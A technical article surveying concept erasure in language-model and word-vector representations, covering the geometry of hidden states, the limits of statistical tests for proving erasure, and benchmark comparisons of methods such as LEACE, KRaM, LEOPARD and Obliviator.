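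BERT normalises the output of each layer, so its representations lie on an ellipsoid shifted by a learned constant. Most newer models normalise only the input to each component. Their residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, has no fixed length, so it doesn't have this leak. Averaging the vectors of all the words in a text also removes the constraint. However, Zhang and colleagues propose an architecture that keeps the residual stream at a constant length, which would extend the leak to every layer.

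Even before the gain, the vectors do not lie exactly on the sphere. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) points out that they are slightly shorter than √p because LayerNorm adds a small constant to the variance to avoid division by zero. With a constant of 0.00001 and a variance of 1, the squared length falls short of 768 by 0.008, which is far too little to obscure a gap of 32.

### One text, one vector

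Without added randomness, a model gives the same text the same vector every time. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoder-only models, which generate text from left to right, also give different texts different vectors. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their vectors at the last position is an analytic function of the model's weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the two vectors differ. Random initialisation therefore avoids the zero-volume set with probability one, and they show that gradient descent does not lead into it.

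They also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models and found no two the same. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. Rounding the models' weights to 4 bits produced no matches either. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) reports that rounding the vectors themselves produced no matches at 8 bits but a small number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

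Projecting out a direction hardly ever gives two texts the same vector. It does so only if the difference between their original vectors is an exact multiple of that direction, and a finite set of texts has only finitely many pairwise differences. Even if an edit reduces a 768-dimensional vector to one weighted sum of its coordinates, almost any choice of weights still gives every text its own value. The mutual information between the representation and the concept therefore stays exactly the same. If each text has one label and the two labels are equally common, it is one bit both before and after the edit.

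Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) make the same argument about neural networks trained to remove a sensitive attribute in *10 Years of Fair Representations*. If every layer maps distinct inputs to distinct outputs, no layer removes any information. They list some ways a network can remove information, including coarse rounding, random noise and activation functions such as ReLU, which gives the same output for all negative inputs.

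The same fact calls into question whether the central subspace exists. If almost any single weighted sum identifies the text, it also identifies whatever the text reveals about the concept. Almost every line through the origin is then a sufficient subspace, and these lines meet only at the origin. Existence results for discrete data do not help. The one that *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (2015) mentions requires connected support, which isolated points lack.

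A probe that relies on each text having its own vector is only a lookup table. If the vectors of two classes of texts are independent draws from the same normal distribution, a table of vectors and labels gives the right label for every text in it, but no probe trained on the table can beat guessing on new texts. Cerrato and colleagues similarly caution that a concept may become harder for a classifier to extract even when the mutual information has not changed. For probes that have to generalise, it matters whether the conditions hold for the smooth distribution that the vectors appear to come from.

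A lookup table still threatens privacy, because someone with access to the model can compute vectors for candidate texts, apply the same edit to them and look for a match. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that does this for unedited vectors. Given the vectors at every position, it recovers the text one word fragment at a time. It reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 fragments each from GPT-2 Small without error, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Projecting out a few known directions would leave nearly all candidates distinguishable, so the search could still work. An attacker who recovers the text can then use all of it to guess the author's gender or dialect.

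### How close to normal are hidden states?

Normality matters because it makes uncorrelated parts independent. Some measurements are encouraging. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that, across samples that share a concept, the activations of single neurons in a Llama model had an average skewness close to 0 and an average kurtosis (a measure of tail heaviness) close to 3, as in a normal distribution. *Expected Attention* (2025) reports that the hidden states entering a model's feed-forward layers are roughly normal, apart from a few outliers with heavy tails.

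Other results are less favourable. *Beyond Sparse Weights* (2026) found a median excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of up to 0.55 per coordinate in three trained architectures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) fitted a distribution to the activations of a two-layer model to estimate how often it produces rare outputs. A normal distribution could badly underestimate these frequencies, because it seldom generates the extreme activations that produce them. A Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails, was a better compromise.

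Even an excess kurtosis of 0.55 can leave information about a concept in the kept part. If all of it comes from a difference in scale between texts, as in the earlier example with scales of 1 and 3, half the vectors would be 0.76 times the typical size and half 1.2 times. A histogram of any one coordinate would look nearly normal. But if the concept is present in the half of the texts with the largest |X₁|, the length of the kept part would still predict it with about 60% accuracy.

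Hidden states also vary much more in some directions than in others. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured the average cosine similarity between random pairs of hidden states in 21 models. It ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 at the layers they focused on, so the vectors point in nearly the same direction. In Qwen3-8B, two principal components held 98% of the variance at one such layer. In XGLM-4.5B, an older multilingual model, it took 1,702 components to reach the same share.

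A few coordinates with very large values are part of the cause. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but no more than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. According to *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the most variable coordinate holds about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. If the variance were spread equally over 4,096 coordinates, each would hold 0.02%.

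A normal distribution can have any mean and covariance matrix, so uneven variances alone don't rule out normality, but they make it much more important to project out the right direction. Suppose the data are normal with 4,096 components, two of which hold 98% of the variance equally while the rest share the remainder equally. Each of the two large components then has about 100,000 times the variance of any small one. Suppose also that the concept is the sign of a weighted sum whose weight vector, B, lies almost entirely along one small component but tilts 0.6 degrees towards a large one. The large component then contributes most of the sum's variance. Projecting out B, as SUP does, leaves the large component almost unchanged, so a probe on the kept part is still right 90% of the time. Projecting out ΣB instead would reduce the probe's accuracy to 50%.

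A concept can also lie entirely in the small components, as in Jacobson and Kwon's toy example. Holmström and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish ten languages. At the layers where two components dominated, probes on those two performed at chance, while probes on all the remaining directions were 96% to 99% accurate.

### Why concept directions need not be typical

High-dimensional data gives a general reason to expect normality. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) describes the Diaconis–Freedman effect, in which most low-dimensional projections of a high-dimensional distribution look like a mixture of normal distributions with the same centre and different scales. Under stricter conditions, they look like a single normal distribution. According to *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008), it is enough for the data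 vectors to have nearly the same length and be nearly perpendicular. Raw hidden states with cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 are far from perpendicular, though subtracting their mean helps.

Leeb (2013), in *On the conditional distributions of low-dimensional projections from high-dimensional data*, proved a related result about the conditions behind SIR and SAVE. Under some regularity conditions, for most directions β, the conditional mean of any other projection given β'X is nearly linear in β'X, and the conditional variance is nearly constant. *On conditional moments of high-dimensional random vectors given lower-dimensional projections* (2014) covers conditioning on several directions at once. Neither result covers all directions.

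*ICA Lens* (2026) shows how much that matters in language models. It projected activations from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B at a million word positions onto three kinds of directions, and measured the excess kurtosis of each projection. Projections onto random directions were nearly normal. Projections onto directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild an activation from a few features at a time, were less normal, and those onto directions from independent component analysis were the least normal. Independent component analysis searches for non-normal directions, which partly explains its result. The sparse autoencoder result is better evidence, though these networks also favour features that are usually inactive and occasionally strong, which produces heavy tails.

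Projections onto random directions usually don't show this structure. Suppose two equally common classes in 768 dimensions have means 4 standard deviations apart along one direction. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.036 with that direction, so projecting onto it leaves the means only 0.14 standard deviations apart, and the histogram looks like a single bell curve. The histogram along the concept's own direction has two clear humps. Erasure methods pick directions because the classes differ along them, so a theorem about most directions gives little reassurance about the ones these methods pick.

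These theorems also concern only a few projections at a time, while full erasure requires the removed part to be independent of everything that remains. For example, if a vector is uniformly distributed on a sphere in 768 dimensions, any few of its coordinates are almost indistinguishable from independent normal variables. But the absolute value of its first coordinate, X₁, can be calculated exactly from the other 767.

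## Can the conditions be tested on data?

Data can show that an edited representation still carries a concept, but without further assumptions no sample can show that the concept is gone. The corrected guarantee's two conditions (sufficiency, and independence of the removed and kept parts) and its conclusion (full erasure) are all statements about independence, so an analyst can try to test each of them. As before, U is the weighted sums B'X from the supposedly sufficient subspace, V is the kept part and Z is the concept.

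- The sufficiency test checks whether V and Z are independent given U.
- The overlap test checks whether U and V are independent.
- The erasure test checks whether V and Z are independent.

### Testing sufficiency

A statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the independence holds if the data look incompatible with it. The test's level is the highest probability of rejection it allows when the independence holds, usually 5%. Its power is the probability of rejection when the independence fails.

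Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no sufficiency test can be both valid for all continuous data and useful. If a test of conditional independence keeps its false-alarm rate at or below 5% for every continuous distribution, its power is at most 5% against every alternative, which is no better than raising the alarm at random 5% of the time. The result holds at every sample size, even if all the values lie in a bounded region.

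The problem remains even when the concept, such as gender, has only a few values. Shah and Peters note that only the conditioning variable, here U, has to be continuous. Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*, state the result for the case where the other two variables are both discrete. If U took only two values, one could split the texts by U and run an ordinary independence test in each group, but no value of a continuous U occurs twice, so there are no such groups.

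The new proof by Neykov and colleagues shows why sufficiency is hard to test. Suppose sufficiency fails in a representation, so V helps to predict the concept even given U. We can then change the far decimal places of U to encode each text's label. This barely moves the vectors, but U now determines the label, so sufficiency holds. A valid test can reject sufficiency on at most 5% of samples from this altered distribution. It could check for one particular code in the decimals, but there are infinitely many codes, and no finite sample can rule them all out. The test can therefore seldom reject sufficiency on the original data either.

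*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the opposite error. Let C be a standard normal number, and let A and B each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of C plus separate noise. A and B are independent given C, but they look strongly dependent and C looks irrelevant. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 digits, so an analyst would never see the digit that A and B share.

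These results undermine the suggestion by Shi and colleagues that conditional-independence tests could verify SFP's projections. A test that is valid for every distribution passes at least 95% of the time whether or not the projection is sufficient, so passing is not evidence of sufficiency. Shi and colleagues don't try such a test in the simulation that violates their assumption.

### What smoothness assumptions restore

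A sufficiency test can have power if we assume that distributions change smoothly with U. Neykov and colleagues require that when U changes slightly, the distributions of the other two variables given U change by at most a constant times that amount. This rules out codes hidden in the decimals of U. Their test divides the range of U into bins, measures dependence within each bin and adds up the results. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a related test, which swaps values between data points with similar conditioning values.

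When U is one-dimensional and the other two variables are discrete, the smallest departure from conditional independence that the best test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), so halving it takes 5.7 times as much data. Neykov and colleagues note that this matches the rate for smooth testing problems in one dimension. If the match holds for ten removed directions, the rate would be n^(−1/7), and halving the detectable departure would take 128 times as much data. The theorems don't cover a kept part with hundreds of continuous coordinates, so an analyst would have to test a summary of it, such as whether a probe's score is above or below its median.

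Data can't confirm the smoothness assumption, because the decimals could encode the concept without being noticed. The assumption can also fail in ordinary cases. In the earlier counterexample, X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.8 and the concept is present when X₁ is positive. X₁ is sufficient, but the probability of the concept jumps from 0 to 1 at X₁ = 0. Among texts with X₁ between −0.5 and 0.5, X₂ averages 0.2 when the concept is present and −0.2 when it is absent. A test for dependence within such bins would therefore wrongly reject sufficiency. Narrower bins reduce this error but leave fewer texts in each.

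Most tests in common use replace the bins with regressions. Shah and Peters's generalised covariance measure predicts both variables from the conditioning variable and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. For erasure, one regression would predict the concept from U, and the other a coordinate of V from U. The test is valid if the product of the regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. But it averages over all values of U, so it misses errors that are positively correlated for some values of U and negatively correlated for others. The kernel conditional independence test (KCI), from 2011, can detect such patterns and also compares nonlinear functions of the variables.

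KCI is known for false alarms, which He and colleagues trace to errors in its regressions. If both regressions are slightly wrong in related ways, their errors are correlated even when conditional independence holds. This spurious correlation doesn't shrink with more test data, but the threshold for an alarm does, so with enough test data a false alarm is almost certain. Fitting the regressions on separate data doesn't solve the problem. In one of He and colleagues' simulations, the false-alarm rate was 21%.

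*Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) reports a similar pattern on hard benchmarks. All the methods kept false alarms under control when they had oracle knowledge, but the competing methods had trouble when they had to learn from data, and the paper's own method did better. Computing time is another obstacle. KCI's typically grows with the cube of the sample size, according to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), so doubling the number of texts makes the test take eight times as long.

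Shah and Peters mention that conditional independence becomes testable if one knows the distribution of one variable given the conditioning variable. Language models have an advantage here because the distribution of V given U doesn't involve the labels, so an analyst could estimate it from almost unlimited unlabelled text. The analyst would then generate artificial kept parts for each text from its value of U and check whether the real kept parts are more closely related to the labels than the artificial ones. But this requires an accurate model of hundreds of dimensions, and errors in that model would again cause false alarms.

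### Testing independence by shuffling

The overlap test and the erasure test are tests of unconditional independence, so an analyst can control their false alarm rate exactly by shuffling the data.

This takes a measure of dependence, such as distance covariance, which SFP's Theorem 3.3 uses and which is zero only under independence. Draw three texts at random, and mark the second and third with one and two asterisks. The squared distance covariance of V and Z is

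E|V − V\*||Z − Z\*| + E|V − V\*| E|Z − Z\*| − 2E|V − V\*||Z − Z\*\*|.

If the concept has two equally common values, coded 0 and 1, the formula simplifies to

(2a − b₀ − b₁)/8,

where a is the average distance between texts from different classes, and b₀ and b₁ are the average distances between texts from the same class. For the earlier example with classes N(0, 1) and N(0, 9), a is 2.523 and the within-class distances are 1.128 and 3.385. The result is 0.067, so distance covariance registers the dependence even though the two averages are equal.

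The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) uses similarities instead of distances, for example exp(−|V − V\*|²/2ℓ²). The analyst chooses the length ℓ, which sets the scale of the patterns that HSIC detects best. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019) explain in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* that generalised versions of the two measures are equivalent, with each choice of distance corresponding to a choice of similarity.

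A permutation test of V and Z has three steps.

1. Compute the measure on held-out texts.
2. Shuffle the labels among the texts and compute it again. Repeat this 999 times.
3. Find the share of the 1,000 values, including the original, that are at least as large as the original. Raise the alarm if this share is 5% or less.

If V and Z are independent, the original labelling behaves like another random shuffle, so its measured dependence ranks in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This holds for any sample size and any measure of dependence.

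The held-out texts must not have been used to fit the edit. LEACE makes the class averages exactly equal on the data it was fitted to, while shuffled labels give slightly unequal averages. On that data, the original labels would look less related to the vectors than the shuffled ones, and the edit would pass the test too easily. The texts must also be independent of each other. If each author contributed fifty tweets, the analyst should shuffle labels between authors, because otherwise differences in personal style can look like differences in dialect.

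The overlap test shuffles the values of U instead of the labels. It needs no labels, so the sample can be very large. With a large enough sample, the test will almost certainly reject the condition, because real representations never meet it exactly. It is more useful to measure how much of the variance of U a flexible regression on V can explain. For the word vectors edited with SUP, this would help show which of the two possible explanations for the SVM's 72.5% accuracy is correct.

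The erasure test does not rely on sufficiency, because it checks directly for full erasure, whichever method produced V. If V and Z are dependent, the edit has failed even if U was sufficient. Sufficient dimension reduction is then only a way of proposing an edit, and the other two tests are mainly useful for finding out why an edit failed.

### Why passing the erasure test is not proof

For any fixed form of dependence, the power of a permutation test with HSIC approaches 100% as the sample grows. But no single sample size is enough for every form of dependence, and with long vectors the sample needed can be very large.

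*Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2019) showed that distance covariance and HSIC detect only linear dependence between two vectors when both are very long relative to the sample. A binary concept is not a long vector, but Chakraborty and Zhang found a similar limit for comparing two classes. When the vectors being compared are long, the combination of distances in the formula above, 2a − b₀ − b₁, reflects only differences in the class averages and in the total variance.

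If the coordinates of long text vectors are only weakly related, all pairs of texts are about equally far apart. Distance is the square root of squared distance, and the square root is almost linear over such a narrow range. The average distance therefore depends on little more than the average squared distance, which the class averages and total variances determine.

For example, suppose V has 768 independent standard normal coordinates, and the concept is present when V₁ and V₂ have the same sign. A probe that multiplies these two coordinates can always tell whether the concept is present. But the two classes have the same averages and the same total variance. With 10,000 held-out texts, the distance-covariance test detects the dependence between V and the concept in about 6% of samples, hardly more than its false-positive rate. It would need about 245,000 texts to detect the dependence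 half the time.

Zhu and colleagues suggest computing the measure for each coordinate separately and adding up the results. This would help if, say, one class were more spread out along V₁ and the other along V₂. It does not help in the example, because V₁ and V₂ are each independent of the concept on their own. Chakraborty and Zhang propose a measure that works with groups of coordinates. It could detect this leak if V₁ and V₂ were in the same group, but an analyst would have no way of knowing which coordinates to group.

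Hidden states can also cause the opposite problem. In some of the models that Holmström and colleagues studied, two principal components held nearly all the variance. Distances then depend almost entirely on those two components, and a test based on distances can easily miss a concept that lies in the others. Whitening the vectors first gives every direction the same weight, but it also makes the data truly high-dimensional.

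### No upper limit on the best probe

An upper limit on the accuracy of any probe would be more useful than a passed test, but no sample can support one without assumptions. An example of such a limit is 95% confidence that no probe can be more than 53% accurate.

Suppose an analyst has 10,000 labelled texts, and no two have the same kept vector. The labels may be independent coin tosses, in which case no probe can beat 50% accuracy. Or someone may have tossed a coin once for every possible vector, recorded the results in a table, and given each text the label listed for its vector. A probe that contains the table is then always right. Because no vector occurs twice, the 10,000 labels are independent coin tosses in both cases, so the data can't be used to tell the cases apart. A valid method for computing 95% upper limits on probe accuracy must report 100% at least 95% of the time in the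 table case, so it must do the same when each label is an independent coin toss.

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved a precise version of this for confidence intervals on the probability of a label given the vector. If the vectors have a continuous distribution and the true probability is 0.5 everywhere, any 95% interval that is valid without assumptions has an average length of at least 0.95, however large the sample. A procedure that ignores the data can do as well by reporting the whole range from 0 to 1 in 95% of cases and an empty interval in the rest. If the true probability is 0.1 everywhere, the average length is still at least 0.75.

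Computers store vectors with finite precision, so there are only finitely many possible vectors. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) shows that the intervals can shrink only if the number of distinct vectors that make up most of the distribution is small compared with n², because otherwise hardly any vector occurs twice in the sample. For 10,000 labelled texts, n² is 100 million, and people write far more different texts than that. Knowing the exact distribution of the vectors does not improve the bound, so unlabelled text does not help here, although it does in the sufficiency test.

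The coin-toss table is artificial, since nobody could learn it from examples. A useful upper limit therefore has to exclude such cases by assumption, for instance by covering only probes of limited complexity.

The same problem affects estimates of the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each text the label of the most similar text in its training data. For the table, it would be wrong half the time, so an estimate based on it would put the Bayes error near 50%, when the true value is zero. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) note that, without assumptions, there is no guarantee of how close an unrestricted classifier is to the Bayes error, and that convergence to it can be arbitrarily slow. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) add in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* that researchers had usually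 compared such estimators only on synthetic data with known distributions. Good results on such data are little evidence that an estimator works on a language model's vectors.

Mutual information is no easier to bound from above, which is what erasure requires. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) addresses lower bounds instead. It proves that an assumption-free lower bound computed from N samples can't exceed roughly the logarithm of N. That limit doesn't matter for a binary concept, which can share at most one bit of information with any variable.

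Upper bounds do exist if both variables take finitely many values. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a formula for the necessary sample size, which grows with the number of possible pairs of values. If an analyst sorts the kept vectors into ten cells and the concept is binary, the paper's simpler, worst-case formula requires about 1.35 million labelled texts to estimate the mutual information to within 0.09 bits with 95% confidence. The estimate covers only the information in the cell numbers, so a probe that uses the full vectors could still recover much more.

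### A checking procedure

Checking is still worthwhile, because a single probe that clearly beats guessing on fresh texts proves that erasure failed. The analyst should first split the texts, by author if possible, into separate sets for fitting the edit, training probes and testing, and then run five checks.

1. **Compare the class averages.** Measure the gap between them on texts not used for fitting, and shuffle the labels to see how large a gap arises by chance. A significantly larger gap means that not even linear erasure holds.
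2. **Test the kept part against the removed part.** Compute their covariances, then see how well a flexible regression predicts U from V. Unlabelled texts are enough for this.
3. **Test the kept part against the concept.** Run the permutation test on the whole vector, on single coordinates and on groups of coordinates, with and without whitening. Running many tests makes a false alarm more likely, so compare the most extreme result with the most extreme result from each shuffle.
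4. **Train probes of growing size on growing amounts of data.** Start with a linear probe and go on to quadratic ones and neural networks. If accuracy is still rising at the largest training set, more data would probably raise it further. Cerrato and colleagues use automated machine learning for this purpose, with software that searches over preprocessing steps, types of model and settings. The outcome then depends less on which probes the researcher thought of trying.
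5. **Plant a known leak.** Add a weak dependence on the concept to the kept vectors, repeat the other checks, and find the weakest leak that they detect.

Suppose the best probe is right on 50.8% of 4,000 held-out texts, half from each class. The standard error is 0.79 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 49.3% to 52.3%. The interval includes 50%, the accuracy of guessing, but it applies only to that one trained probe on texts of the same kind. A larger network, or the same network with ten times as much training data, could still score well above 52.3%. If the analyst tried twenty probes and picked the best by its score on these same texts, the interval isn't valid even for that probe, because its score is probably partly luck. Picking the probe on one set of texts and measuring its accuracy on another avoids this problem.

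An analyst can measure how sensitive the checks are by planting leaks in the data. For example, the analyst could shift the vectors of one class by a tenth of a standard deviation along one direction. If the vectors were otherwise normal and independent of the concept, the best probe would then be right 52% of the time. To plant a nonlinear leak, the analyst could pick 20% of the texts at random and flip the sign of V₁ where necessary, so that in those texts V₁ and V₂ have the same sign exactly when the concept is present. A probe that uses this pattern would be right 60% of the time. The checks might well catch the 52% leak but miss the 60% one, because only the shift changes the class averages.

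## How much do nonlinear probes recover after erasure?

After linear erasure, nonlinear probes recover nearly all of the erased information. A small neural network predicted gender from BERT's vectors with 99.4% accuracy before LEACE and 98.6% after it. Methods that target nonlinear dependence remove much more, and some reduce probe accuracy to near chance. But the scores depend heavily on the choice of probe, and the same method can look almost perfect in one study and almost useless in another.

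### Protection against one kernel

In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg used an SVM to recover gender from supposedly debiased word vectors. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues tried to remove gender nonlinearly. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two vectors, and it corresponds to a list of nonlinear features, such as products of coordinates. Their method computes 1,024 approximate features for each GloVe vector and runs R-LACE on them to remove one direction. It then trains a neural network to produce an ordinary word vector whose features resemble the edited ones.

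Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel tested separated male-biased from female-biased words with more than 99% accuracy, where guessing gives about 50%. Erasure did not fully protect even against a classifier with the same kernel and settings as the erasure method. After erasure, such a classifier was right on average 59% of the time with a polynomial kernel, 69% with a Gaussian kernel, and 75% with a Laplace kernel.

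The erasure gave almost no protection against other probes. A classifier whose polynomial kernel had different settings reached 98%. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97%, whichever of the seven kernels or kernel combinations was used for the erasure. These probes succeed because the method performs linear erasure on a longer vector, which stops linear classifiers on one list of features. Another kernel supplies other features, and a neural network can combine the features that remain.

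A word association test did not detect the failure. The effect size for the link between gendered names and scientific or artistic fields fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 for every kernel, including the linear one.

### Matching the classes with a projection

A more direct approach is to search for a projection after which the classes have the same distribution. LEOPARD, which Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, introduced, does this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two classes A and B it is

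MMD² = E k(V_A, V_A\*) + E k(V_B, V_B\*) − 2E k(V_A, V_B),

where k is a Gaussian kernel, V_A and V_B are kept parts from the two classes, and an asterisk marks a second, independent draw from the same class. In the population it is zero exactly when the two distributions coincide. For a concept with two values, MMD² is a constant multiple of HSIC with a suitable kernel on the labels.

The user chooses how many dimensions to keep (the rank r), and gradient descent searches for the orthogonal projection of that rank with the smallest MMD. Approximately matching the distributions does not make their averages exactly equal, so a "cascaded" version applies a LEACE-style projection first. The cascaded version usually erased more at the same rank, and the LEOPARD figures below come from it.

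Saillenfest and Lemberger compared LEOPARD with two methods that train neural networks to edit the vectors. KRaM, from Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, pushes texts with the same concept value apart while keeping the whole cloud of vectors about the same size, so that the classes have to overlap. Its measure of size is the coding rate, the number of bits needed to record the vectors to a fixed precision:

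R(V | K) = ½ log₂ det(I + c VV' ∘ K).

The rows of V are the edited vectors, c is a constant, and ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. K has a 1 where two texts share a label and a 0 elsewhere. KRaM maximises

R(V | K) − λ|R(V) − b|,

where R(V) is the same formula without K, b is its value before the edit, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the classes could expand without mixing, and a curved boundary would still separate them. FaRM, a 2022 method, uses the same principle for categorical concepts. For such concepts, R(V | K) depends only on the second moments of each class, so classes with different shapes can score equally well.

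The first data set in the table contains tweets, balanced for both dialect and sentiment. Their vectors come from DeepMoji, a network trained on tweets with emoji. The second data set contains biographies, with vectors from BERT. The probes are small neural networks.

| Edit | Tweets: rank | Dialect recovered (%) | Sentiment accuracy (%) | Biographies: rank | Gender recovered (%) | Occupation accuracy (%) |
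|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 88.0 | 75.8 | 768 | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| LEACE | 299 | 84.5 | 75.7 | 767 | 98.6 | 79.8 |
| FaRM | 264 | 53.7 | 73.9 | 759 | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 168 | 53.7 | 73.9 | 593 | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| LEOPARD, higher rank | 150 | 80.4 | 74.7 | 350 | 67.4 | 72.7 |
| LEOPARD, lower rank | 15 | 57.2 | 70.2 | 150 | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Constant guess | – | 50.0 | 50.0 | – | 53.5 | 33.5 |

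On the tweets, FaRM and KRaM are clearly better than LEOPARD. They bring dialect recovery to within four points of chance and lose only two points of sentiment accuracy. On the biographies, they lose more than half of the occupation classifier's advantage over a constant guess, while LEOPARD hides gender about as well and keeps much more occupation accuracy. Some loss of occupation accuracy is unavoidable because gender and occupation are correlated.

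On GloVe vectors, where guessing gives 50%, probes recovered gender with 96.3% accuracy after LEACE, 52.7% after FaRM and 51.8% after LEOPARD with 125 of 300 dimensions. LEOPARD also did less damage than FaRM to the similarities between words, whose correlation with human judgments fell from 0.70 to 0.64 after LEOPARD and to 0.57 after FaRM.

### What the ranks say about small subspaces

The rank of a projection is a good measure of how drastic the edit is, because a projection deletes everything in the removed dimensions and leaves the kept ones unchanged. Rank is not a good measure when a neural network makes the edit. For example, FaRM's output on the biographies spans 759 of 768 dimensions, but much of the information about occupation has become unusable.

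LEOPARD's ranks are also relevant to sufficient dimension reduction. Two linear edits that delete the same directions keep the same information, even if only one is an orthogonal projection. Searching all orthogonal projections that remove q dimensions therefore covers every linear edit that removes q dimensions, including SUP, LEACE and projecting out ΣB. If a few directions carried the concept, and the rest of the vector were independent of them, one of these projections would fully erase the concept while removing only a few dimensions.

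Saillenfest and Lemberger did not find a small set of directions whose removal prevents nonlinear recovery, which is a poor result for a method meant to remove only a few. Gender recovery was 97.1% after they removed 18 of BERT's 768 dimensions, 86.3% after 168, 72.6% after 368, and 55.9% after 618. On the tweets, removing half of the 300 dimensions lowered dialect recovery only from 88.0% to 80.4%.

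These results don't prove that no better projection exists, because gradient descent can stop at a local optimum. With hundreds of dimensions, MMD also detects little beyond differences in averages and total variance, the same weakness that Chakraborty and Zhang found in distance-based comparisons of two classes. A projection that hides a subtler pattern might then score no better than one that leaves it intact. Still, anyone who claims that erasing a small subspace is enough now has to produce one whose removal stops a similar probe from recovering the concept.

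### Obliviator

Obliviator drops the restriction to projections. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, describe a procedure that changes the vectors gradually:

1. Train a small neural network, the encoder, to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept. The loss also rewards dependence on the original vector and on the encoder's current input. If task labels are available, it rewards dependence on those too, and Akbari and colleagues call this version supervised.
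2. Consider smooth functions of the encoder's output that have zero covariance with the concept labels. Among these, find the ones most strongly related to the original vector, the current input and the task labels. This is an eigenvalue problem.
3. Use the values of those functions as the input to a new encoder, and repeat until probes for the concept are close to chance.

The second step makes useful information easier for the next encoder to preserve. Without it, a single encoder lowered gender recovery at first, then oscillated without reaching chance. Erasure also slows as recovery approaches chance. For BERT's biography vectors, the unsupervised version took 22 seconds to reduce gender recovery from 99.4% to 70%, and 324 seconds to reduce it from 60% to chance.

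Akbari and colleagues tested each stage with ten probes and reported the highest accuracy. Three probes were neural networks with two hidden layers, and seven were Gaussian-kernel SVMs with different settings. After erasure with Obliviator, accuracy was approximately at chance on the biographies and on two sets of tweets. With the best competing method, from a group that included INLP, FaRM and KRaM, accuracy stayed 8 to 12 points above chance on BERT's original vectors and 12 to 14 points above chance after BERT was fine-tuned for the task.

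The method works in stages, so it produces a curve of task accuracy against leakage. The table gives one for DeepMoji vectors, without task labels. The columns differ in how closely dialect and sentiment are linked. In the 80% column, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones are in African American English.

| Dialect recovery | 50% split | 60% split | 70% split | 80% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
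| Before erasure | 75.4 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| 75% | 75.3 | 74.7 | 73.9 | 70.4 |
| 65% | 74.8 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 64.1 |
| 55% | 74.5 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 57.8 |

The entries are sentiment accuracies in percent. In the balanced data, reducing dialect recovery to 55% lowers sentiment accuracy by less than one point. This is close to KRaM's result on similar tweets, 73.9% sentiment accuracy with 53.7% dialect recovery, though the probes used on Obliviator were stronger.

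In the 80% split, the same reduction lowers sentiment accuracy by almost 15 points. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to skewed samples biasing the estimate of HSIC. Part of the loss would remain even with unlimited data. If a sentiment classifier is right about 75% of happy and 75% of sad tweets in both dialects, its output alone predicts dialect with 65% accuracy (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25). An edit that hides dialect in such a population must therefore damage sentiment prediction too.

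Erasing gender reduced task accuracy less in more capable models. On the biographies, GPT-2's trade-off between occupation accuracy and gender recovery was similar to BERT's. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat kept more occupation accuracy at the same level of gender recovery. When the erasure used task labels, gender recovery from DeepSeek's vectors fell to chance with only a mild loss of occupation accuracy. Akbari and colleagues conclude that better models keep gender and occupation more separate.

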